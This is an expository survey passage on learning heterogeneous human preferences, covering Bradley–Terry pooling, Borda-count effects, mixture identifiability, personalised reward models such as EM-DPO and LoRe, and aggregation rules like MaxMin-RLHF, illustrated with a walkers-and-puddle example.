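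Ordinary records sometimes contain a similar experiment, because a walker who thinks the puddle is an inch deep learns its real depth the first time she steps in it. If she goes straight on her first crossing and detours from then on, a false belief explains her record better than indifference to wet feet, though a passing mood could produce the same pattern. Corrections also help because they inform the walker. If an app sends type B walkers round the puddle and tells them why, and they keep overriding it, they probably prefer the short way.

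Asking people is easier, and they can readily answer a question like "Did you see the puddle?", but questions about values are harder. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values. Asking is therefore most useful for learning what people knew and which options they had, since an analyst can often check those answers.

Short-sightedness is the hardest case, because even complete evidence can leave disagreement about what a person values. Suppose a walker chooses the detour every evening and the puddle every morning. Evans and colleagues would take her undiscounted utilities as her preferences, which favours the evening choice. That seems right for their example of a man who smokes every day and wishes he could quit. It is harder to defend for someone who has thought about it and would rather live for the moment.

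## Latent types in preference comparisons and language-model training

Developers of language models learn what people want mainly by showing them two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They then train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. The people they ask disagree, as the walkers do, but the usual method fits one reward function to all of them. Each person often makes only a few choices, and the training method ignores who made them.

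### From trajectories to comparisons

The standard model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If $u(y)$ is how much a person wants answer $y$, she prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{u(y_1)}}{e^{u(y_1)} + e^{u(y_2)}} = \sigma\bigl(u(y_1) - u(y_2)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. It is the Boltzmann model for a single choice between two options, with $\beta = 1$ and no later consequences. The walkers' choice at the original fork was already a comparison of this kind.

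Comparisons remove some of the ambiguity of trajectories. A person judges a whole answer, so the analyst doesn't have to work out how much of a choice reflects what comes later. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all the answers to a prompt changes no comparison, so there is one unknown constant for each prompt, rather than one for each state. The scale of each person's reward is also still unknown. Mistaken beliefs remain a problem too, because someone who doesn't spot a false statement may prefer the answer that contains it.

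People can also compare things they could not produce themselves. Few people can steer a robot arm well, but most can say which of two movements they prefer. However, each comparison carries little information, as Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*. A comparison provides at most one bit, whereas a demonstration records an action at every step.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network $r(x,y)$ that scores answer $y$ to prompt $x$. With $y^w$ for the preferred answer and $y^l$ for the rejected one, training maximises

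$$\sum \log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\bigr)$$

over all the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward model is a pooled fit, because nothing in the formula depends on who made the choice.

### When a mild majority meets a strong minority

Suppose 60 per cent of people mildly prefer a short answer, with a reward gap of 0.5, and 40 per cent strongly prefer a long one, with a gap of 3. If the two groups' rewards are on the same scale, the average reward of the short answer minus that of the long one is $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.9$, so the long answer is better on average. The pooled model may favour either answer, depending on how reliably people choose.

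| Rationality parameter $\beta$ | Short answer chosen | Pooled fit's gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | −0.44 |
| 2 | 44% | −0.24 |
| 4 | 53% | +0.11 |
| No mistakes | 60% | +0.41 |

When people make many mistakes, the majority often fail to choose the short answer they mildly prefer, and the long answer wins. As people make fewer mistakes, the majority's votes for the short answer approach 60 per cent of the total. The minority's votes can barely increase, because at $\beta = 1$ they already pick the long answer 95 per cent of the time. Once the majority choose the short answer more than five times in six, it wins however strongly the minority prefer the long one. Data with fewer mistakes can therefore move the pooled model further from the average.

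*The Sign Estimator* describes the same distortion, in which the standard method gives too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang note that developers deploy models trained this way to users with diverse preferences, and that it is unclear whether the models satisfy those users even on average.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

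Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out in general what a pooled reward model learns. Their term "hidden context" means anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as her type, her mood, the day of the week, or the instructions she received.

A model trained on comparisons pooled across people provably ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an answer to one of the others. The proof assumes that every pair of answers comes up equally often and that the model can give each answer any score.

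Suppose there are three answers and people make no mistakes. Sixty per cent rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The pooled model gives B the highest score, although most people prefer A. This may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks B last. But if people had compared only A and B, without C, the model would have scored A higher. Developers can therefore change which of two answers a model scores higher by changing the other answers they ask about, even if nobody's preferences change.

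The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the majority pretend to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 40 per cent and C's rises to 50, so A wins with 60.

A single Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce this table. Most people prefer A to B and everybody prefers B to C, so the model would predict that nearly everybody prefers A to C, but only 60 per cent do. *MiCRo* (2025) proves that, on such mixed populations, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no amount of data can remove.

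Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the possible harm with a chatbot that advises American students on college applications. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Leaving the grant out helps most users slightly and badly hurts those who need it, but the pooled model gives a higher score to answers that leave it out.

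Pooling does less harm when the differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. The pooled model then usually ranks answers in the same order as their average rewards. The grant example does not meet this condition because the differences are concentrated on one topic.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can, in general, recover the average from anonymous comparisons. For example, if people choose the short answer 39 per cent of the time, the population may be the 60–40 mixture above, with an average gap of −0.9, or everybody may have the same gap of −0.44. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and shows that the Borda count also governs direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

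### Detecting disagreement without finding types

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In one version, answer $y$ has a mean score $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$, and the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y_1) - \mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2 + s(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s(y)$ suggests that people disagree about the answer.

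The researchers tested the method on comparisons that Anthropic had collected under two sets of instructions. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers combined the data without labeling which instructions applied to each comparison. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one, using prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

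| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model in the table is a second version, which assigns each answer a probability distribution over a fixed set of scores. The cautious variant scores an answer by a value near the bottom of its distribution, so it gives low scores to answers that some raters would strongly dislike. The improvement comes from this change, because without it the distributional model ranked harmful answers first more often than the ordinary model did.

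The method also detected that the data were mixed. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but 53% for both together. These figures are useful mainly for comparison, since the second version gave 63%, 53% and 41% on the same data.

Even so, the method does not find types, because it treats the scores of two answers as independent draws. It can represent that people disagree about answer A and about answer B, but not that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B. The analyst needs a mixture model to capture that pattern.

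### One comparison from each person

In a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each type $k$ has its own utilities $u_k$, and the share of people who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_{k} \rho_k\, \sigma\bigl(u_k(y_1) - u_k(y_2)\bigr)$$

When there are only two answers and each person chooses once, the types cannot be identified, as in the puddle example with one crossing per walker. Adding more answers helps, even if nobody chooses twice. With $n$ answers there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and for each pair we can observe the share of people who choose one answer over the other. A model with two types has $n-1$ utilities per type, since one answer's utility can be set to zero, plus one mixing weight, for a total of $2n-1$ parameters.

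| Answers | Observed shares | Unknowns for two types |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |

At least five answers are needed to give enough equations. Even with enough equations, there might have been several solutions, because the equations are polynomials. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) resolved this open question by proving that five answers are enough for generic identifiability. The proof shows that if one well-behaved example has a unique solution, almost all cases do. The researchers used algebra software to find such an example.

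The remaining exceptions can matter. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a simple example in which half the population has utilities $u$ and the other half has the opposite, $-u$. Every comparison then splits evenly whatever $u$ is, so the data can't be used to infer what either half wants.

The same cancellation can happen in part of a population. If 40 per cent of people don't care which of two answers they get, they choose each one half the time. If half of that 40 per cent instead strongly prefer one answer and the other half prefer the other just as strongly, the group still chooses each answer half the time. Anonymous comparisons of two answers therefore cannot distinguish an indifferent group from an evenly divided one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines this kind of ambiguity, in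 which observed disagreement may reflect lasting differences between people, indifference hidden by a forced choice, or both.

A choice among three answers can distinguish a divided group from an indifferent one. If half of the divided group has utilities of 2, 0 and −2 for the three answers and the other half has −2, 0 and 2, the group chooses them 44, 12 and 44 per cent of the time. Indifferent people choose each a third of the time. The divided group chooses the middle answer less often because each half prefers another answer.

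Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that one three-way choice per person can be enough to recover the distribution of tastes. The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the features vary freely, that people's tastes are independent of which answers they see, and that extreme tastes are not too common.

With two options, a known shared taste can serve the same purpose, as the walkers' dislike of a longer detour did in the earlier example with continuous tastes. When everyone shares a known taste, no two people can have exactly opposite tastes overall.

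### Longer rankings

People can also rank several answers. The usual model is Plackett–Luce, in which a person picks her favourite by the Boltzmann formula, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m-1} \frac{e^{u(y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{m} e^{u(y_j)}}$$

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, ask how many types such rankings can reveal. If everybody ranks the same $m$ answers, a mixture of $K$ types always has some exceptions when $m \le 2K - 1$. For two types the bound is exact, so four answers are enough to rule out exceptions altogether. Generic identifiability allows many more types. It holds for $m \ge 6$ whenever

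$$K \le \left\lfloor \frac{m-2}{2} \right\rfloor!$$

This gives two types with six answers, six types with eight, and 24 types with ten.

The paper's example of the danger is a well-known study of an Irish election, which fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates. Five candidates are too few to rule out exceptions for four types, and the generic theorem requires at least six, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

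In practice, people often rank only part of a list. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, show that some pairs of two-type mixtures remain indistinguishable if the data contain only comparisons of two answers, even when people also name their favourite from the full list. Any of the following is enough to remove these exceptions:

- each person's top three, in order
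- some people's top two, in order, and other people's comparisons of two answers
- choices from sets of two, three and four answers
- rankings of four answers at a time

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) applied these results to robots in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*. For each query, a person ranked six recorded movements, because six is the smallest number for which the generic theorem covers two types. A Bayesian method then inferred two reward functions and their mixing weights without knowing who had answered which query. The method also selected each query to be as informative as possible about the rewards and weights.

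In simulations, the two-type model improved as rankings accumulated, but a model with a single reward did not. The researchers also recruited 24 people to rank simulated moon landings. Before each query, they told the participant to prefer either a soft landing or a long time in the air, and hid this instruction from the model. After 9 or 10 well-chosen queries, the method predicted new rankings as well as it did after 15 random queries.

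In the second study, 26 people worked in pairs and ranked videos of a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. This time the participants used their own preferences, and choosing the queries reduced the data needed by about 10 per cent. Both studies tested the choice of queries but did not test whether the two fitted rewards matched the two people in each pair.

### Several answers from the same person

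As with the walkers, the strongest evidence for types comes from the same person choosing repeatedly. Somebody whose rewards for two answers differ by 2 makes the same choice twice 79 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for somebody who is indifferent. Two comparisons per person can therefore distinguish a divided group from an indifferent one, without three-way choices. People may remember their first choice, so it is better to use two different pairs that raise the same issue.

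This also makes the mathematics easier, as Zhang and colleagues explain. If an analyst knows that several comparisons come from the same type, she can use matrix methods like the one used to recover the walkers' detour rates from their crossings. She has only the polynomial equations if the comparisons are separate and anonymous.

This matters more for language models than the theorem about five answers, in which thousands of people compare the same five. A language model's training set has many prompts, often with one pair of answers and one judgement each. Types can then show up only as patterns across prompts, such as one person's steady preference for short answers. These patterns are far easier to see if the data include who made each choice.

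Chidambaram and colleagues describe a third way to identify tastes, which is to collect many comparisons from each person, but they consider it impractical because the number needed grows with the number of parameters in the reward. That is true if the analyst estimates each person's reward separately, but when there are only a few types, a handful of answers per person can be enough, as it was for the walkers.

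*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that even minimal information about the annotators can improve the trained model, and that full feedback from every annotator type makes it possible to learn the policy with the highest average reward.

### A language model for each type

The most direct way to bring types into language-model training is to combine EM with direct preference optimisation (DPO), as Chidambaram and colleagues do. DPO skips the reward model by treating the language model itself as one. If $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ the model after, the implied reward is

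$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_0$. An answer has a high reward if training has made it more likely. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts $\pi$ until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

EM-DPO starts with $K$ copies of the language model and runs EM on the annotators' choices, using DPO instead of IRL in the M-step. It produces a separate language model for each annotator type.

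The first test used short descriptions of personality, such as "act wild and crazy". Each simulated person had one of three personalities and made one choice, picking the phrase they identified with from a set of two or three. The first two personalities were exact opposites and equally common. The table shows how often the fitted models predicted each personality's choices.

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
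|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known, more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved predictions for the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts. But they closed only about a quarter of the gap between the single model and the models trained with the true types, and predictions for the third personality got slightly worse. A choice among three phrases also carries more information than a choice between two, which may account for some of the improvement.

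The second test used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The researchers simulated 1,500 people for training and drew each person's answers to 32 questions from the probabilities recorded for their country. Averaged over the four countries, a single model correctly predicted 73.0 per cent of choices, EM-DPO 73.5 per cent, and models trained on the true countries 74.0 per cent.

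Chidambaram and colleagues emphasise another measure, the reward margin, on which EM-DPO did better than even the models trained on the true countries. They suggest that EM-DPO may have found structure within countries. But the margin measures how strongly a model favours the chosen answer, not how often it is right, and EM-DPO was right slightly less often than the models trained on the true countries.

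Both tests also slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers scored each group with whichever fitted model suited it best. A real system would first have to work out which model suits a new user.

### A code for each person

Training a language model for every type is expensive, and it forces people into a few groups. Poddar and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, instead give each person a code $z$, a short list of numbers that the reward model takes as an extra input. The approach resembles the inference network for demonstrations that Yu and colleagues used. An encoder network reads some of a person's past comparisons, $D_i$, and outputs a distribution $q(z \mid D_i)$ over her code. Training maximises

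$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\Bigl[\sum_j \log \sigma\bigl(r(x_j, y^w_j, z) - r(x_j, y^l_j, z)\bigr)\Bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z \mid D_i)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)$$

The first term favors codes that help predict the person's choices. The second keeps the codes close to a fixed distribution $p(z)$, so that similar people get similar codes and the encoder can assign a code to a new person.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) adapts the method to general preference data. One language model with fixed weights condenses the answers for the encoder, and another learns to score the answers. The system needs no further training for a new user, because the encoder produces a code once she has made a few comparisons.

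In Poddar and colleagues' simulated robot task, two groups of users preferred different goals. The ordinary reward model averaged the two groups' preferences, while the model with codes closely matched both true rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional method assigned high variance to the robot's movements, correctly indicating disagreement, but it did not show which goal each user preferred. In another test with five users, the ordinary model learned only the majority's preferences.

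The codes can also fail without any obvious sign. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that a very flexible reward network may learn to ignore the code when each person supplies few comparisons. Everyone then gets the same reward, as in a pooled fit. This is a serious weakness because sharing information matters most for users who supply few comparisons.

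Kim and Kim's remedy is to invent an opposite for every annotator, who makes the reverse choice in every comparison. Training uses these mirrored choices to guide the encoder. A network that ignores the code cannot fit both an annotator and her opposite. Kim and Kim report that the change reduces the problem and improves predictions.

### Shared rewards with personal weights

A third group of methods builds each person's reward from shared parts. In Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, person $i$ has the reward

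$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, R_k(x,y)$$

where everybody shares the basis rewards $R_k$ and only the weights $w_{ik}$ are personal. One basis reward might favour brevity and another friendliness.

A weighted sum of basis rewards resembles a mixture but makes different predictions. Suppose the two basis rewards are those of the type A and type B walkers. A person with equal weights has a gap of 0.41 and takes the detour 60 per cent of the time. In a mixture with equal weights, she is one type or the other and takes it either 90 or 20 per cent of the time. The weighted sum therefore suits people who vary smoothly, and avoids sorting them into groups that may not exist. Bose and colleagues report that, with only a few examples from each new user, it predicts their preferences better than earlier methods.

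*PAL* (2024) represents each answer as a point in a space learned by a neural network, and scores it by its distance from an ideal point instead of by weights. This naturally describes preferences for a moderate amount of something. For example, two ideal points can describe one person who wants answers of about 100 words and another who wants about 300, whereas a reward that only rises or only falls with length cannot describe either person.

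*MiCRo* keeps the mixture but lets the mixing weights depend on the context. It first fits several reward models to a large set of two-way comparisons without type labels, then uses a small amount of extra information to adjust the weights to the context. If the weights change with the prompt, the components need not represent groups of people. The same person may want caution in an answer about medicine and boldness in a poem, and a component that favours caution would then correspond to a kind of question.

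### Do the fitted groups match real differences?

The tests with known types mostly use simulated people, whom the researchers assigned to types. Real annotators may differ by degrees instead of falling into distinct types, and they may change their minds or answer carelessly. Even in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people sometimes contradicted themselves, so a method that relies too heavily on a few answers will treat some of this inconsistency as real differences in preference.

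Real types may barely affect predictive accuracy, which is the obvious check for them. Suppose 60 per cent of users are of one type and 40 per cent are of another, and everyone picks the answer they prefer 75 per cent of the time. The two types prefer the same answer in four comparisons out of five and opposite answers in the fifth.

| | All users | Minority type |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 71% | 65% |
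| True types known | 75% | 75% |

Perfect knowledge of the types raises overall accuracy by only 4 percentage points. But on comparisons where the types disagree, the pooled model predicts the minority's preference correctly only a quarter of the time. The small overall gains in the opinion-poll test could therefore include larger gains on divisive questions. Reporting accuracy separately for those questions would show whether this is the case.

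In the same example, if the analyst already knows both types and considers them equally likely for a new user, five comparisons on which the types disagree would leave a 10 per cent chance of assigning her to the wrong type. Only one in five randomly chosen comparisons is informative, and even 25 of them would leave a 13 per cent chance. Choosing the questions, as Myers and colleagues do, can replace a set that most users would abandon with a short one.

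A method like *LoRe* has to estimate several weights for each user, so it may need more answers. Each comparison reveals only one noisy choice, so the estimate has to rely on what the method has learned from other people. If each comparison instead revealed the exact probability of the user's choice, five varied comparisons would determine five weights.

A group's preferences can be misread even when the model predicts its choices well. Zhao, Liu and Xia (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of a company that models how buyers' incomes affect their choice between two cars, one of which costs more and uses less fuel. Two settings of the model predict exactly the same choices, but one implies that richer buyers are drawn to higher prices and the other that they are put off by them. The same problem arises with chatbot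 answers. If the longer answers in a data set are also the more careful ones, a group that prefers them may want detail or caution, and these two explanations predict different choices once a model can give a short, careful answer.

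## Acting on inferred types, for one person and for a group

Suppose a navigation app has to choose a path for a walker who has taken the detour on two of her three crossings. Using the true detour rates, the probability that she is type A is 0.717. One of the app's two candidate reward functions describes her preferences, but the app cannot determine with certainty which one.

### Averaging the rewards

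Babeş-Vroman and colleagues choose the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over the type posterior. Write $w_k$ for the person's type posterior and $f_\pi(s,a)$ for how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value of the policy to type $k$ is the sum of $f_\pi(s,a)\,r_k(s,a)$ over all states and actions. Averaging over types and swapping the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_k w_k \sum_{s,a} f_\pi(s,a)\,r_k(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} f_\pi(s,a) \Bigl[\sum_k w_k\, r_k(s,a)\Bigr]$$

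The bracketed term on the right is an ordinary reward function, so the app only has to average the types' rewards, weighted by the posterior, and solve a single MDP.

For this walker, the merged gap is $0.717 \times 2.20 - 0.283 \times 1.39 = 1.18$, so the app sends her round the puddle. She loses 1.39 if she is type B, so the expected loss of this choice is 0.39. Sending her straight on would have an expected loss of about 1.6.

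The rule favours the detour whenever the probability of type A is above 39 per cent, even when the other type is more probable, because type A loses more from the wrong path. Comparing these losses makes sense only if the two types' rewards are on the same scale. The rule also assumes that the new walker comes from the same population as the earlier ones.

### When the average is a poor guide

The merged reward can favour an action that is nobody's first choice. Suppose a narrow path also runs along the edge of the puddle, worth 1.90 to type A and −0.30 to type B compared with going straight. If the walker is equally likely to be either type, the average reward is 0.41 for the detour, 0 for going straight and 0.80 for the edge, so the app picks the edge.

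Guiding her along the edge is sensible if the app has to decide once and can learn nothing more, because she loses only 0.30 whichever type she is. But if the app does this every day, she loses 0.30 each time, although each type has a path on which she would lose nothing. The app also never learns her type from her record, because she is following its instructions.

The merged reward also puts no value on finding out. If the app could learn her type before choosing, she would gain on average

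$$\sum_k w_k \max_a r_k(a) - \max_a \sum_k w_k\, r_k(a)$$

For the walker with two detours, this is $1.57 - 1.18 = 0.39$. A question she can answer reliably is therefore worth asking if it bothers her by less than 0.39, even if the answer will guide only one crossing. If the answer will guide a hundred crossings, the limit rises to 39.

The app could also let her choose. At the two types' usual detour rates, her own choice has an expected value of 1.34 relative to going straight, which is better than the 1.18 she gets from the app, even if every departure from her preferred path is a mistake. The app does better than her own judgement only when the probability of type A is above about 83 per cent or the probability of type B is above about 88 per cent.

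A person who fits none of the types is a harder problem, because the posterior probabilities add up to 1 however badly the types fit. If a walker detours on five of ten crossings, the posterior is 95 per cent for type B, so the app sends her straight on. But only 2.6 per cent of type B walkers would detour exactly five times, and type B gets a high probability only because type A fits even worse.

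The mistake does her no harm if she is indifferent, but if she avoids the puddle on cold days and walks through it on warm ones, the app is wrong on every cold day. It can help to use a prior that allows for new types, or to check whether any type makes her record reasonably probable. When none does, the app should leave the choice to her.

### Planning with the type as a hidden state

An app can take the value of information into account by treating the type as part of the state, but a part it can't observe. Let $x$ be the observable situation and $b$ the current belief, with $b_k$ the probability of type $k$. If the type stays fixed, the best plan satisfies

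$$V(x,b) = \max_a \Bigl[\sum_k b_k\, r_k(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x',o} P(x',o \mid x,b,a)\, V(x',b')\Bigr]$$

where $o$ is what the person does next and the new belief $b'$ comes from Bayes' rule:

$$b'_k \propto b_k\, P(x',o \mid x,a,k)$$

The first term is the merged reward. The second accounts for how the belief will change, so an action that reveals the person's type can be worth taking even if it brings little immediate reward. Asking a question, or waiting to see what the person does, can then be evaluated in the same way as any other action.

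*Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) applies this approach to an industrial robot that holds a box while a person refinishes its surface. The robot has to move and tilt the box into a position that suits the person.

1. Fifteen people demonstrated the task by acting out their own part and telling the robot what to do. A hard version of EM, which puts each sequence wholly in one cluster, grouped the sequences by how likely each action was to follow the one before. It found four clusters, which differed in whether the box went left or right and whether the person had it tilted and lowered.
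2. An IRL algorithm fitted a reward function to each cluster.
3. A planner combined the four types with 726 positions of the box, giving 2,904 states, and computed an approximately best action for each belief. The robot updated its belief by tracking the person's hand.

The researchers then recruited 36 other people and analysed the results for 30. Each person worked with the robot in three ways: giving it spoken commands, letting it use the learned types and rewards, and letting it use types and rewards that an expert had written by hand.

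In both automatic conditions, people agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions than they did under manual control. They also rated the robot as more responsive with the learned rewards than with the expert's. Responsiveness ratings did not differ significantly between the learned rewards and manual control.

The task took 103 seconds on average with the learned rewards, 107 under manual control and 111 with the expert's rewards, but the differences were not significant. Times under manual control varied about four times as much. The task was significantly faster with the learned rewards at two of the four places where people stood, and it was faster under manual control at one, where a few simple commands were enough. Several participants preferred to stay in control, and those who gave commands quickly tended to like manual control more.

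The experiment shows that a robot can use inferred types without slowing people down, but it did not include a robot with a single pooled reward, so the benefit of having types is unknown. The learned types also may not have been lasting preferences. The researchers clustered sequences of actions before fitting any reward, and the best position for the box depended on where they had told people to stand. Everyone stood in all four places, so one person could behave like several types within a single session.

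### One decision for everybody

Hidden-state planning works when each person can have her own path or robot. But a council that can afford only one project has to choose for everybody, and so does a company that trains a single language model.

Suppose there are three types of walker. Type A avoids the puddle, type B walks through it, and a third, less common type pushes prams. The council can resurface the detour, put stepping stones across the puddle, or build a ramp on the detour. The table shows how much each type would gain per walk from each option, compared with the council doing nothing.

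| Project | Type A (55%) | Type B (35%) | Prams (10%) | Weighted average | Worst-off type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resurface the detour | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Stepping stones | 4 | 8 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Ramp | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.3 | 3 |

The stepping stones, which type B would like very much, have the highest weighted average. The ramp wins under the worst-off rule, or maximin, because its smallest gain is the largest of any project's. If everybody votes for a favourite, resurfacing wins with 55 per cent.

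Different voting rules also produce different winners. Resurfacing beats each alternative head to head if everyone votes for what they prefer. But under the Borda count, which a pooled reward model follows, the stepping stones win with 62.5 per cent to resurfacing's 60, because so many people prefer them to the ramp.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe a family of rules that runs from the average to the minimum. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$ for $N$ people, the group's reward is

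$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} e^{\alpha r_i}\Bigr)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the formula becomes the average. As $\alpha$ becomes more negative, the formula gives more weight to whoever gains least, and in the limit only that person counts. The council's choice switches from the stepping stones to the ramp at about $\alpha = -0.6$. The formula makes the compromise between the two rules explicit, but someone still has to choose $\alpha$, and no data on the walkers' preferences can determine its value.

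### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the worst-off rule to language models. They first prove that a single reward model must misrepresent some groups. Let $\phi$ be the parameters of the pooled reward and $\phi_u$ those of group $u$, whose share of the population is $\rho_u$. Then

$$\lVert \phi - \phi_u \rVert \ge \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\rho_u)}{4D}$$

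where $D$ limits the size of the features. With two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the distance between their choice probabilities. The pooled fit averages those probabilities, so it ends up further from a group that is small or has unusual preferences. The researchers then show that a model trained on the wrong reward falls short of the best model for that group, by an amount that grows with the error in the reward.

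The impossibility result rules out less than its name suggests. It compares one model for everybody with a separate model for each group. A model trained for the worst-off group is also a single model, so it can't generally give each group its ideal answers either, but it can divide the shortfall differently among the groups.

Their method uses hard EM to sort the annotators into groups and learn a reward for each group. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current language model and trains the model a little further on that group's reward.

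In the first experiment, 80 per cent of simulated annotators wanted film reviews to be positive and 20 per cent wanted them to be short. Ordinary training of GPT-2, a small language model, produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority. The new method produced reviews that were positive and short. These goals are easy to combine, so the experiment did not show what happens when the groups' goals conflict.

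The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and annotators simulated by GPT-4. The researchers first trained a single reward model on different mixtures of annotations from two groups. When the groups were the same size, its accuracy was 67 per cent for one and 70 per cent for the other. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, its accuracy was 72 per cent for the first group and 42 per cent, worse than chance, for the second.

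They then trained language models and asked GPT-4 how often each group would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's. The table averages their results over three pairs of groups.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off group's reward | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, first group ten times larger | 55.0% | 45.4% |

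Comparing the last row with the second is fairer than comparing it with the first, because EM learned its rewards from 60 annotators split equally between the groups. In that comparison, the second group's advantage is about 4 percentage points. Each figure for a pair of groups comes from 50 prompts, so a difference of that size could be due to chance. The experiment also does not show whether EM would still find the minority if it made up only a tenth of the annotators.

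### What each rule needs from the fitted model

The weighted average is meaningful only if every type's reward is in the same unit. As in the earlier choice between two paths, changing one type's assumed rationality parameter can reverse which option has the higher average, without changing any prediction.

The worst-off rule needs a shared unit and a shared zero, but people's choices don't reveal how well off they are to begin with. If walkers with prams start out 4 better off than the others, their totals become 5, 4 and 10, and the stepping stones become the best project for the worst-off type. The same problem affects language models, because comparisons leave an unknown constant in each group's reward. Measuring each group's gain over the original model fixes the zero, but assumes the original model is a fair starting point.

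Maximin is also sensitive to how finely the analyst divides people, because it can protect only the minorities that the model represents as separate types. Suppose she fits two types instead of three, and the walkers with prams are merged with type B. If the merged type's gains are the average for its members, they are 1, 6.2 and 3.7. Maximin now picks the stepping stones, the one project that does nothing for walkers with prams.

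Fitting too many types causes the opposite problem. Suppose a faulty sensor creates a spurious type containing 2 of the 2,000 walkers. Its fitted gains are 1 for resurfacing, 0 for the stepping stones and −1 for the ramp. The worst-off rule then chooses resurfacing, although the weighted averages change by less than 0.01. Dirichlet process models tend to produce tiny extra clusters like this, so using them with the worst-off rule is risky unless a minimum type size is set. But any minimum also excludes real groups that are smaller than it.

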